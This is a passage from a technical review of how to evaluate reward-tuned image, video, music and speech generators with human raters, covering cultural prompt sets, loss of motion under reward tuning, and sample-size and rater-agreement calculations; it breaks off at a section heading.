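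*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that ask for scenes instead of objects. Its 983 prompts cover greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in ten countries. A prompt for a Hindu wedding, for instance, doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire, but people who know such weddings expect both. Three raters judged each of 3,637 images from four generators. They gave less than full marks for alignment with the prompt 44% of the time. In 50% of those cases the image failed on something the prompt stated, in 31% on something the prompt only implied, and in 18% on both.

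Other human evaluations focus on language. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) includes prompts in several languages, with at least five raters per image. *Large Multilingual Models Pivot Zero-Shot Multimodal Learning across Languages* (2023) introduces Chinese Drawbench, a set of 174 prompts with separate questions about overall preference, alignment and fidelity. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes expert ratings of a bilingual generator and competing models on 240 prompts, with separate results for English and Chinese.

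None of these evaluations compares a reward-tuned generator with its own base model, so their scores don't show whether tuning helped or hurt. No published study seems to have had people make this comparison on a set of cultural prompts.

CulturalFrames provides some evidence about the rewards themselves. UnifiedReward's scores had a rank correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of alignment, not far below the 0.38 between human raters, but only 0.17 with ratings of image quality. The model it was built from had correlations of 0.17 for alignment and 0.01 for quality, so training on general preference data had improved its scoring of cultural images even though that data didn't target culture. HPSv2 did relatively poorly on the overall rating, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of people and prompts behind it. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment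 Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward for cultural alignment and tests whether it scores the culturally preferred image in a CulturalFrames pair higher, but doesn't test a generator tuned on that reward.

### Who should rate, and what to ask them

A rater who doesn't know Hindu wedding customs won't notice that the fire is missing from a generated scene. Nayak and colleagues therefore required raters to be nationals of the country who were born there, had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there, though they relaxed the last condition for China. They acknowledge that nationality is a rough guide to culture. A rater from Delhi, for example, may know little about a harvest festival in Kerala, so it helps to ask raters whether they know a custom before they judge how it is depicted.

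Translated prompts also need careful checking. For *SoS*, native speakers approved or corrected machine translations and could rephrase anything that sounded unnatural. This is quick, but people may look less carefully for errors when a draft seems plausible. To catch these, a second speaker could translate the result back into English without seeing the original. The check should come before anyone generates images, because a bad translation can look like a failure of the model.

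Raters should then answer three separate questions:

1. Does this look like something from your country?
2. Are the details right for what the prompt describes?
3. Does the image rely on a stereotype?

Tuning could improve results on one question and worsen them on another. For example, a reward that favours vivid colours and ornate clothes might make an Indian wedding easier to recognise but also more of a cliché. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a single overall score could hide it. In CulturalFrames, the overall score correlated more strongly with alignment (0.68) than with stereotypes (−0.21).

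The order of the questions can also distort the results. CUBE asks raters how faithful an item is only if it appears to come from their country. Suppose 80 of the base model's 100 images pass the first question and average 4.0 for faithfulness, while only 50 of the tuned model's images pass and average 4.2. The tuned model has the higher average because its worst images failed the first question and were never scored for faithfulness. Reporting the pass rate alongside the average keeps readers from mistaking this for an improvement.

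Stereotypes are hard to judge from a single image, as Nayak and colleagues point out about their own study. If a model is prompted for "a Japanese woman at work", one image of a woman in a kimono is unremarkable, but a kimono in all eight images is a stereotype. To judge stereotyping, raters should therefore see several images per prompt from each model, which would also reveal diversity collapse.

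### When groups use the scale differently

A common objection to comparing countries is that people from different places use rating scales differently, so a 3 from a strict group may mean the same as a 4 from a generous one. Nayak and colleagues noticed that raters in Asian countries tended to give lower scores on several questions. In CUBE, the average realism of landmarks also varies a lot by country.

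| Raters | Imagen 2 | SDXL | SDXL minus Imagen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| Japan | 1.7 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Brazil | 2.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| Nigeria | 2.9 | 3.6 | +0.7 |

Each group rated only images of its own country's landmarks, so the averages can't show whether Japanese raters were stricter than Indian ones or the images of Japanese landmarks were worse. The last column mostly avoids this problem because it compares the two generators within each group. The Indian and Japanese averages for realism differ by about two points, but both groups rated the two generators nearly equal.

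A simple model of ratings explains why the differences are safer:

rating = a + b × quality

A group's rating can be modelled as a + b × quality, where a is the group's general strictness or generosity and b is how far it spreads its ratings. Subtracting the base model's rating from the tuned model's removes a but not b. If quality rises by 0.6, a group with b = 1 reports a gain of 0.6 and a group with b = 0.5 reports a gain of 0.3. Both groups agree that the model improved, but comparing the sizes of their gains would be misleading because the change in quality is the same.

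Side-by-side choices within one group also remove b, because raters only say which image is better. If the tuned model wins 60% of comparisons among Brazilian raters and 40% among Japanese raters, different habits in using a five-point scale can't explain the gap. Groups may still differ in how often they declare ties, so the study should report wins, losses and ties separately for each group.

Separate questions about accuracy and stereotypes are still necessary alongside paired choices, because if a whole group of raters prefers attractive faces or glossy food, they will favour them in every pair.

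## Prompt sets for video, music and speech

Video, music and speech play out over time, so a tuned generator can get worse in ways that people can't detect from any single moment of its output. For example, every frame of a video can look good even though the runner in it never moves.

### What VBench asks for

Studies of tuned video generators often report scores on VBench. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) divides video quality into 16 dimensions and provides about 100 prompts for each.

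| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Change over time | Subject consistency, background consistency, temporal flickering, motion smoothness, dynamic degree |
| Single frames | Aesthetic quality, imaging quality |
| Content | Object class, multiple objects, human action, colour, spatial relationship, scene |
| Style and overall match | Appearance style, temporal style (such as camera movement), overall consistency |

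Dynamic degree measures whether a video contains large movements. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture shifts between frames. Huang and colleagues included it because a static video can score well on the other four measures of change over time. The generators they tested show this trade-off between movement and consistency. VideoCrafter scored 89.7% on dynamic degree and 92.9% on background consistency, while LaVie scored 49.7% and 97.5%.

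Each dimension has prompts suited to it. The prompts for subject consistency all describe something that moves, such as an animal or a vehicle, because movement makes it harder to keep the subject looking the same. The human-action prompts cover 100 actions from an existing collection of action videos. Another 800 prompts cover eight categories of content, including food, people and vehicles.

To check the automatic scores, people compared videos from four generators in pairs, judging one dimension at a time. Each generator made five videos per prompt, which gave 30 comparisons per prompt and about 3,000 for a typical dimension. The human and automatic win rates correlated closely. But the four generators were quite different, and ranking them is easier than detecting a modest decline after tuning. Qwen-Image-Bench and GenAI-Bench's human ratings of videos have the same limitation.

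### Rewards for video

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also developed Flow-GRPO, introduced VideoReward, which other papers also call VideoAlign. They collected 16,000 prompts from the internet, expanded them with a language model and made 108,000 videos with 12 generators. Annotators then compared 182,000 pairs on visual quality, motion quality and match to the text. Because ties were common, the researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that predicts them. With their settings, the formula gives two videos with equal scores a 67% chance of a tie.

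VideoReward scores visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately. Only the text score uses both the video and the prompt. The visual and motion scores use the video alone, so they don't change when the same video appears with a different prompt. This is sensible, but the motion score can't take into account how much movement the prompt asked for.

A video reward model can also become outdated. The earlier reward model VideoScore agreed with people on 71.7% of pairs in a set of mostly older, two-second videos, with ties excluded. On longer videos from newer generators, agreement was 50.2%, no better than guessing. VideoReward reached 73.6% on the newer set. So even when the prompts are ordinary for a reward model, the videos may be unlike anything in its preference data. Subject matter can also cause problems. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes evidence that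 general video rewards miss qualities that matter in anime, such as stylisation and consistent characters.

Some developers of video generators apply an image reward to individual frames. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) reports that using ImageReward on randomly chosen frames lowered a measure of motion by more than 10 percentage points. ImageReward scores each frame separately, so its score can reflect whether a frame shows a galloping horse but not whether the horse moves in the next frame.

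### When the score rises and the motion stops

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tuned the video generator Wan2.1 with several combinations of rewards and tested it on VBench.

| Reward used in tuning | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.2% | 76.0 |
| VideoReward | 2.8% | 71.0 |
| VideoReward, with HPSv3 replacing its visual score | 5.6% | 80.4 |
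| The same, plus a reward for movement | 75.0% | 84.1 |

VideoReward's motion score was part of the reward in all three tuned versions, yet two of them produced videos with almost no movement. The third row would most mislead a reader who looked only at the overall score, which is more than four points above the base model's even though hardly any of the videos contain large movements.

The last row may overstate the improvement. Choi and colleagues calculated the new reward with optical flow, which VBench also uses to measure dynamic degree, so the rise to 75% partly reflects tuning on something close to the test. A shaky camera might raise both the reward and the VBench score. The base model in the table also ran without guidance. With guidance, it scored 65.3% for dynamic degree and 83.1 overall, which leaves the tuned model only one point ahead overall. All of these scores are automatic,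 so they don't show whether people would prefer the livelier videos.

The target for a reward can matter as much as the choice of reward. In *CoRe* (2026), which updates the reward model during tuning, aiming for a fixed high score reduced dynamic degree from 68.1 to 56.9, while basing the reward on the gap between real and generated videos raised it to 69.4.

The same experiments show why average consistency scores are hard to interpret. One of the CoRe methods increased the number of moving videos from 50 to about 60 out of 72. Subject consistency stayed at 0.98 for static videos but fell from 0.95 to 0.90 for moving ones, where the movements had become larger. Conversely, tuning could raise the average just by making some videos static. Consistency scores are therefore more informative when researchers report them separately for moving and static videos.

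Tuning doesn't always reduce movement. In *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), the dynamic degree of Wan2.1 rose slightly, from 35.6 to 36.5, and motion smoothness and subject consistency improved. The starting value is much lower than the 54.2% that Choi and colleagues report for a base model of the same name and size. This suggests the two tests used different settings, so the change within each study is more meaningful than a comparison between them.

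### Would people notice?

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested people and reward models on altered versions of clips that generators had edited according to an instruction, such as a request to change someone's clothes. They repeated frames to make the movement stutter, or repeated the first frame throughout to stop it. VideoReward's motion score ranked an altered clip above the original in 98% of cases, and its average rose from −0.65 for the originals to −0.13 for the frozen clips. The text score ranked an altered clip first in only 22% of cases.

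In a study with 25 raters, 30 source videos and 500 votes, people had no such difficulty. They preferred the original to the mildly stuttering version 96% of the time and to the more severe one 98% of the time. Excluding predicted ties, VideoReward's motion score agreed with the majority of raters in only 23% of the trials with altered motion. However, the raters didn't compare a tuned model with its base model, and the study apparently left out the completely frozen clips.

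In *DenseDPO* (2025), Wu, Kag and colleagues noticed that annotators often chose a clean, slow video over a lively one with distorted limbs or flickering. They used about 10,000 of the annotators' choices to tune a generator with DPO, the approach behind Diffusion-DPO. The generator's videos then had less motion, which appears to be partly due to the annotators' preferences.

The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues' raters compared versions of the same clip, so the stutter was almost the only difference. Wu and colleagues' annotators compared videos that started from different noise, and the one with more movement had more opportunities for errors. A study of a tuned generator usually resembles Wu and colleagues' comparison. If researchers ask only which video is better, people may vote for the one that barely moves, and the researchers will then count the loss of motion as an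 improvement.

Raters can see a difference in movement when asked about it separately. Wu and colleagues developed DenseDPO, an alternative to ordinary DPO in which both videos in a pair start from a partly noised copy of the same real video and so have similar movements. In a human study with 128 prompts, participants saw much more movement in DenseDPO's videos than in those from ordinary DPO, but rated the two about equally on visual quality, consistency and match to the text. Both models were tuned, so this result doesn't measure any loss of movement from the base model.

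The best example of a human comparison with the base model is probably still the Diffusion-DRF study described earlier, in which the tuned model finished 12 points ahead. That overall margin doesn't show whether movement increased or decreased.

### Prompts that require movement

A loss of motion counts against alignment only if the prompt asks for motion. These invented prompts show how much the wording matters.

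| Prompt | What a nearly still video would get wrong |
|---|---|
| "a dog in a park" | Nothing the prompt mentions |
| "a dog running across a park" | The movement, though a dog frozen in mid-stride may pass at a glance |
| "a dog drops a ball, barks at it and picks it up again" | Most of the events |
| "a dog asleep in a park, filmed with a fixed camera" | Nothing, but a model tuned to add movement may fail |

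The last prompt matters because developers may reward movement to correct for lost motion. A test of only action scenes would favour a generator that can no longer keep a camera still.

Wu and colleagues' automatic results come from VideoJAM-bench, which has 128 prompts with difficult motion, and MotionBench, which has 419 prompts for energetic human actions. The table gives two measures of motion, one from VBench and one from VisionReward, a model that predicts human ratings.

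| Prompts | VBench, base / after DPO | VisionReward, base / after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| VideoJAM-bench | 84.2 / 80.3 | 0.680 / 0.535 |
| MotionBench | 83.7 / 72.6 | 0.840 / 0.709 |

Both measures fell on both sets. The loss was larger on MotionBench by VBench's measure but larger on VideoJAM-bench by VisionReward's, so it's unclear which set is better at revealing it. Wu and colleagues didn't test ordinary prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether prompts about movement reveal more. Choi and colleagues saw the movement disappear on VBench's general suite. As with the Flow-GRPO images, choosing the right measure may matter more than finding unusual prompts.

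VisionReward's text-alignment score rose on both sets, from 0.770 to 0.867 on VideoJAM-bench, even though these prompts ask for movement. A single automatic alignment score is therefore not a reliable check that a video contains the action its prompt asks for.

The choice of prompts did matter when Liu and colleagues tuned a generator with VideoReward's labels. One version was penalized for moving away from the base model, by an amount that varied over the denoising steps. The table shows how often VideoReward scored this version's videos above the base model's.

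| Prompts | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBench | 87.8% | 82.4% | 51.0% |
| VideoGen-Eval | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
| TA-Hard | 84.3% | 83.1% | 38.0% |

Tuning did not seem to change how well the videos matched VBench's prompts. On VideoGen-Eval and TA-Hard, the tuned model clearly matched the prompts less well, which a developer using only VBench would have missed. Liu and colleagues wrote TA-Hard because they considered the prompts in VBench and VideoGen-Eval fairly easy to follow. In a typical TA-Hard prompt, a lion dribbles a football while a zebra tries to block it, so each animal needs its own action. Yet the loss was larger on VideoGen-Eval than on TA-Hard. Judging from its percentages, TA-Hard probably had only about 70 comparisons, so the difference could be noise.

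With a constant penalty, the tuned model was ahead on all three qualities and all three sets. Liu and colleagues also had people compare this version with the base model on VideoGen-Eval, using the same random seeds for both models. Two annotators judged each sample, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers report that the human ratings supported the improvement. The version that lost alignment doesn't appear to have been part of the human comparison, though it would have been the more useful test for overoptimisation. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that VideoReward can keep giving high scores to videos that people consider much worse.

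*VBench-2.0* (2025) is a better starting point than the original suite for testing sequences of events. Its dimensions include the order of motions, complex plots and camera movement, and people have labelled their preferences for each. The human comparisons again cover different generators, including HunyuanVideo. *VBench++* (2024) extends the original suite to videos that start from an image, which could help show whether a tuned generator just repeats that image instead of animating it.

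Mazes offer an even stricter test of sequence. In *Wan-R1* (2026), the generator had to make a video of an agent finding its way through a maze. When a multimodal language model supplied the reward, the generator learned to show the agent moving confidently along plausible but wrong paths. A rater with the correct route could catch this error by checking every turn, but a rater who judged only how smoothly the agent moved would miss it. For ordinary prompts, such as the one about the dog and the ball, raters can similarly mark which events happened and then whether they happened in the right order.

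### The time it takes to judge a video

Video and audio take longer to judge than images because raters have to play them. A study that compares two models on 100 prompts, with five pairs of outputs per prompt, has 500 pairs to rate. If the outputs are five-second videos watched one after the other, playing every pair once takes about 83 minutes. If they are three-minute songs, it takes 50 hours. Neither figure includes replays or time to answer questions.

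An overall judgement can also hide changes in which video is better from moment to moment. When Wu and colleagues asked annotators to compare paired videos second by second, each video was better for part of the time in more than 60% of pairs. Someone who gives only one verdict must decide whether three good seconds make up for two bad ones. But labelling 10,000 pairs by the second took about as long as labelling 30,000 pairs as a whole. A study could save money by asking for second-by-second answers on only a random subset of pairs.

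Automatic judges are also less reliable on longer videos. VideoReward agreed with people on 71.9% of one-second segments but only 59.7% of five-second videos. The language model o3 reached 53.5% on whole videos, little better than chance, but 70.6% when the researchers gave it one-second segments and combined its answers. Judging segments separately works for faults such as blurred faces, but not for checking the order of events across segments, such as whether a dog barked before it picked up a ball.

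Selecting among finished videos may also understate the loss of motion that tuning can cause. When Li and colleagues tuned the editing model UniVideo with a composite reward, motion fell by 61%. They saw no comparable loss when they used the same kind of reward to choose the best of several ordinary outputs, probably because those outputs included few nearly frozen videos, while tuning could create them. The effect also depends on the model, since that reward increased motion by 19% on a second generator, CogVideoX-2b.

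### Music

The search for this comparison covered video but not speech or newer music systems, so no human studies of those appear below, though they may well exist. The failures described for music and speech are mostly plausible effects of the rewards that still need testing.

A music prompt usually describes a genre, some instruments, a mood and perhaps a singer. MusicCaps, which Google researchers released in 2023 with their generator MusicLM, contains about 5,500 captions that musicians wrote for ten-second clips. The captions are detailed enough to test instruments and style, but ten seconds is too short to show whether a chorus returns or a song has an ending.

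*MusicRL* (2024), also from Google, is an early example of reward tuning for music. The researchers tuned one version of MusicLM on automatic scores for audio quality and match to the text, and another on a reward model trained on about 300,000 user choices. Human raters preferred both versions to the original, and a version combining the two methods did best. This is good evidence that tuning can improve music, but an overall preference doesn't rule out losses in particular genres.

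A reward for audio quality may push every recording towards the same polished production. The prompt "A garage band recorded on a cheap cassette player" would expose this, as long as raters judge the match to the prompt before they say which clip they enjoy. A reward for matching the prompt may favour the most obvious features of a genre, such as an accordion in every French song. Researchers could test for this by leaving a whole genre out of the tuning prompts and asking listeners who know that genre to judge the results.

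Vocals need their own prompts. A prompt such as "Solo cello with no singing" tests whether the generator adds unrequested vocals. When the prompt supplies lyrics, listeners who understand the language should judge separately whether the words are clear and whether the singing sounds natural.

A reward that averages scores from short sections can stay high even when a long piece is badly structured. A hypothetical three-minute song has 18 ten-second sections. Seventeen score 0.8, but the last scores 0.2 because the song breaks off abruptly. The average is still 0.77. A song that repeats one pleasant loop could average 0.8. Prompts such as "a quiet piano piece in which drums enter after one minute" make the structure part of the request, and raters have to hear the whole piece to judge it. Raters need only a short excerpt to check for hiss or a missing instrument, so a study can use full-length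 listening for only some of its prompts.

### Speech

A speech generator receives a text to read and often a short recording of a voice to copy. Three natural rewards are how accurately speech-recognition software transcribes the generated speech, how highly a model predicts listeners would rate its quality, and how closely the voice matches the recording.

Recognition accuracy usually means a low word error rate:

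word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words in the text

If the text is "She never said that" and the software transcribes "She never said hat", one of the four words is wrong, so the word error rate is 25%. A recording that stresses "she" and one that stresses "never" both have an error rate of zero, although they mean different things, and so does a completely flat reading. Tuning on this reward could therefore make speech slower, clearer and more monotonous without lowering the reward. A predicted quality score might help, but it could also favour a calm, professional voice over an angry or frightened one.

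The text should vary in ways that test more than pronunciation.

| Kind of test | Example | What listeners should judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hard text | A phone number, a tongue twister or an unusual surname | Whether every word is correct |
| Intonation | "You're leaving tonight?" | Whether it sounds like a question |
| Emotion | "I found the letter", read once with relief and once with anger | Whether the two readings convey the right feelings |
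| Another language | A sentence whose meaning depends on tone, in Mandarin | Whether a native speaker hears the intended words and a natural accent |

Listeners should judge naturalness before they see the text, because reading the words first makes unclear speech easier to understand. They can then check the words. To test emotional speech, the prompts should pair the same sentence with each emotion, so that listeners can't guess the emotion from the words.

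### The speaker as a second held-out dimension

A test prompt can combine a new sentence with a voice from the tuning set, or the reverse, so a speech study has to report whether it held out the texts, the speakers or both. Holding out a speaker means keeping all of that person's recordings out of the tuning set, not just the ones used in the evaluation.

In this invented example, the figures are wins minus losses for naturalness, comparing a tuned model with its base model.

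| | Ordinary text | Hard text |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers from the tuning set | +6 points | +4 points |
| New speakers | −3 points | −12 points |

A study with only familiar speakers would report a gain on both kinds of text. New speakers lower the result by 9 points for ordinary text, and hard text lowers it by 2 points for familiar speakers. If the two effects simply added up, the result for new speakers with hard text would be −5. The actual result is −12, which suggests that the combination causes a further drop. Only a study that tests new speakers and hard text together can detect it.

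The number of speakers matters as well as the number of clips. Two hundred clips that use the same four voices provide little evidence about how a model handles new speakers, and even less if the four have similar accents. The base and tuned models should receive the same reference recordings, and listeners should hear the reference when they judge whether the voice matches. Listeners should rate naturalness in a separate question, since a generator could resemble the reference more closely by copying its microphone hum.

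### What carries over from images

The basic comparison between a base model and its tuned version, with separate questions about fidelity and alignment, is the same in every medium.

Image prompts carry over less well to video. They mostly describe a state, so a video with no motion can fully satisfy a prompt such as "a giraffe underneath a microwave". They remain useful for checking composition, which was harder for the early video generators that Huang and colleagues tested than for image generators such as SDXL. LaVie scored 96.8% on human actions but 33.3% on prompts with multiple objects. For a tuned version of such a model, the action prompts would be better for detecting damage because the score has more room to fall.

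The comparison method also has to change. Raters can view two images or two silent videos side by side, but they have to hear two songs or voices one after the other. By the end of a second three-minute song, they may remember the first only vaguely. Playing each model first in half of the comparisons stops the order from favouring one model, but it doesn't help raters remember what they heard first. For long pieces, listeners can write down faults as they hear them and choose between the two only at the end.

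## How many prompts, samples and raters a study needs

A human study estimates the rating change ΔH from a limited number of prompts, images and people, and each adds error. Hiring more raters is often the easiest way to enlarge a study, but it reduces only the error that comes from raters.

### Three sources of error

Suppose each rater grades both images in a pair from 1 to 5, and d is the tuned model's grade minus the base model's. As in the comparisons between countries, general strictness cancels out of d. The variance of the average d is

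variance = V_prompt / P + V_image / (P · S) + V_rater / (P · S · R)

for P prompts, S pairs of images per prompt and R raters per pair. V_prompt measures how much the effect of tuning differs between prompts, V_image how much it differs between pairs of images for the same prompt, and V_rater how much people disagree about the same pair. The standard error is the square root of the total. The table uses invented values of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for the three.

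| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Raters per pair | Total judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 300 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 300 | 0.082 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.088 |

The last design has ten times as many judgements as the one above it but a larger standard error. P divides all three terms and R divides only the last, so a study with 100 prompts and one pair per prompt would have a standard error of 0.087 even with unlimited raters.

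The formula assumes different raters for each pair. If the same three people judge everything, their tastes affect every prompt, and adding prompts doesn't remove that error. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulates studies of text summaries with 100 documents, three judgements per summary and between 3 and 75 annotators. When the analysis accounts for individual annotators, power depends on how many there are and how evenly they share the work. Psychologists have the same problem when they show a sample of words to a sample of people. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) notes that most power formulas don't cover such designs. For reaction times, it recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, for instance from 40 people and 40 words. *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects* cites a finding by Westfall and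 colleagues that power stops rising after a certain number of participants unless researchers also add stimuli.

Studies of text evaluation disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on items or on raters. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating n documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends more raters per item, but its simulations compare three raters per item with ten, so the ten-rater design also has more ratings in total. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) is harder to reconcile with the formula, because it holds the total number of ratings fixed and finds that as many as 100 per item can give more reproducible results. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator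 Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item in one dataset rose from 40 to 100 once the simulation tracked each rater's behaviour across items. The choice of metric may explain part of the conflict. A metric that depends on the spread of opinion about each item needs many ratings per item, but ΔH is a plain average, for which the formula favours more prompts.

Cost is a better argument for extra raters. With one pair per prompt, the most economical number is about

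R = √[ V_rater / (V_prompt + V_image) × cost of a prompt / cost of a judgement ]

With the invented variances, the first fraction is 1. If writing and checking a prompt costs nine times as much as one judgement, three raters per pair is best. If the prompts come free from a published suite, one rater per pair is enough, except on a subset where several raters judge each pair to measure agreement.

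### How many prompts a paired choice needs

The simplest calculation assumes one independent verdict per prompt and no ties. Let p be the tuned model's true win rate. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of prompts is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)² = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 on the left comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The final constant is also 1.96, but only by coincidence. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses 2.63 as the final constant, for 90% power.

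| True win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | 784 | 1,052 |
| 60% or 40% | 196 | 263 |
| 70% or 30% | 49 | 66 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts. A category of 18 prompts, about the average for DrawBench, can reliably detect only win rates of about 83% or higher. By an exact calculation, the tuned model would have to win at least 14 of the 18 prompts to show a significant difference, and a model with a true win rate of 83% does so about 82% of the time. A DrawBench category can therefore reveal a very large decline, but a tie does almost nothing to rule out a modest one.

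Ties raise these numbers, because the calculation counts only decisive verdicts. In the Diffusion-DRF study of video, 54% of judgements were ties. At that rate, 784 decisive verdicts would take about 1,700 prompts.

Taking a majority vote among several raters can reduce the number of prompts a study needs, but the reduction depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose the tuned model's win rate is 60%. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing it on every prompt, a majority of three chooses it 65% of the time. The study then needs about 90 prompts instead of the 196 it would need with one rater per prompt, but the total number of judgements rises from 196 to 270. If the tuned model is clearly better on 60% of prompts and clearly worse on the rest, all three raters agree every time and the study still needs 196 prompts. Real studies fall between these cases.

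Small differences are common. In Lee's analysis of Pick-a-Pic, 14.2% of comparisons had a win rate between 40% and 60%. Lee suggests estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 implies a full study of about 731 judgements. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so it is an unreliable basis for planning. It is safer to calculate the sample size from the smallest loss that would matter to users.

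Lee also proves that when a difference is spread evenly over kinds of prompts, no allocation of judgements does much better than a proportional one. When most of the difference comes from a few kinds, a small first round that finds them can save effort. Reward tuning may often produce such uneven differences, since the gains in Bhatnagar's study were concentrated on position prompts. A developer could rate 30 prompts of each kind and then spend the remaining budget on new prompts of the kinds that look worst.

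### Judgements of the same prompt are not independent

A study with 100 prompts and eight judgements of each has 800 judgements, which looks like enough to detect a 55% win rate. But, as in Sauer and colleagues' study, agreement between raters makes these worth fewer than 800 independent judgements. With m judgements per prompt and a correlation ρ between them,

effective number = P · m / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

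If ρ is 0.3, the 800 judgements are equivalent to about 258 independent ones, enough to detect a win rate of about 59%. Adding raters can't raise the effective number above P/ρ, which is 333 here.

In the Diffusion-DRF study, the published 95% interval for the margin was +5 to +19 points. If all 9,600 judgements had been independent, it would have been about +11 to +13. The published interval is as wide as roughly 350 independent judgements would give.

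A bootstrap over prompts accounts for this without estimating ρ. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps every judgement for each drawn prompt, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Bhatnagar used this method with the same draws for every model. In the first human check, Bhatnagar also gave both images of a prompt to the same labeller so that a strict labeller would affect both models alike. Near copies, such as DrawBench's seven phrases in three settings each, should stay together in the draws.

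### How stable are published rankings?

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found that 17 had no human evaluation. Of the other 20, 18 gave the number of samples but only four gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported how well raters agreed. Many used fewer than 100 samples per model.

To find out how many prompts a ranking needs, one study generated images from 1,000 COCO captions with four generators and collected three ratings of fidelity and alignment for each image and for the real photographs. It then randomly drew smaller sets from the 1,000 captions, 500 times for each size, and recalculated the average ratings. With small sets, the models' ranges of averages overlapped heavily, so the choice of captions could reverse a ranking.

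The paper gives two figures for the number needed. Its description of the experiment says that these four models need more than 100 prompts for consistent conclusions, while its survey section cites the same experiment as evidence that a stable ranking needs more than 500 samples. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may come from how close some of the models' scores were. On fidelity, the closest two models, GLIDE and CogView2, were 0.37 points apart, and a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings indicates that the overlap between them would end at about 70 captions. On alignment, LAFITE and CogView2 were only 0.18 points apart, and the same calculation gives about 330. So 100 prompts would be enough for the clearer gaps, and 500 is a cautious figure for the whole ranking. "Samples" could also mean images, since 100 captions, each with four generated images and a photograph,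 come to 500 images, but the surrounding text counts samples per model.

Neither figure is a general rule, because both are based on four unrelated generators from 2021 and 2022, and a tuned model is often much closer to its base than those generators were to each other. With a similar spread of ratings, a study would need about 1,600 prompts to detect a difference of 0.1 points with 80% power, although comparing the two models prompt by prompt would reduce that number.

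### What rater agreement depends on

By Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used in the Gecko study, raters agreed much less on DrawBench than on COCO captions.

| Prompts | Fidelity | Alignment | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 0.41 | 0.48 | 18 seconds |
| PartiPrompts | 0.21 | 0.40 | 18 seconds |
| DrawBench | 0.13 | 0.19 | 14 seconds |

Otani and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of DrawBench's prompts, which include rare words, misspellings and long texts. That is plausible, but raters also spent less time on these prompts, which may mean they took less care. The figures also aren't quite comparable, because alpha rises when the rated images differ widely in quality. The COCO ratings apparently included real photographs, which scored 4.49 for fidelity, while the generators scored between 1.77 and 3.09.

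In the pilot studies, more specific questions and answer labels raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment. Screening raters helped even more. Workers who had only passed an age and experience filter rated real photographs 0.97 points above Stable Diffusion's images for fidelity, while workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification rated them 1.93 points above. Careless raters had made a real difference look about half as large, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts.

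Otani and colleagues also collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images, one real and one generated for each of 13 captions. When they randomly drew only a few of the 60 ratings, Stable Diffusion's images sometimes appeared to match the captions better than the real photographs did. They had chosen captions on which raters disagreed in a pilot, so results would usually be more stable than this. Collecting 60 ratings per image also gives a precise result for those 13 captions but little evidence about others.

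Ku, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ImagenHub*, ran a smaller test with ten raters and 15 images from Midjourney. Alpha was about 0.70 with three raters and 0.64 with ten, while the average score hardly changed, so they chose three raters for efficiency. Fifteen images from one model are too few to settle how many raters a study needs, and a stable average for those images doesn't show that 15 prompts are enough. Eldesokey and colleagues found that 30 prompts per skill and four or five annotators gave stable estimates of agreement, but they were comparing ways of asking questions. When comparing two generators, 30 verdicts are enough to detect a difference only if the win rate is about 76% or higher.

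Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. Bhatnagar's labellers judged only whether images were correct, and Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.95 for one pair and 0.84 for another. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, alpha was above 0.5 for nearly all ratings of single images but below 0.5 for six of the 12 side-by-side comparisons. People often disagree when two images are about equally good, so low agreement in a side-by-side study doesn't always mean the raters are poor.

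### How many images per prompt

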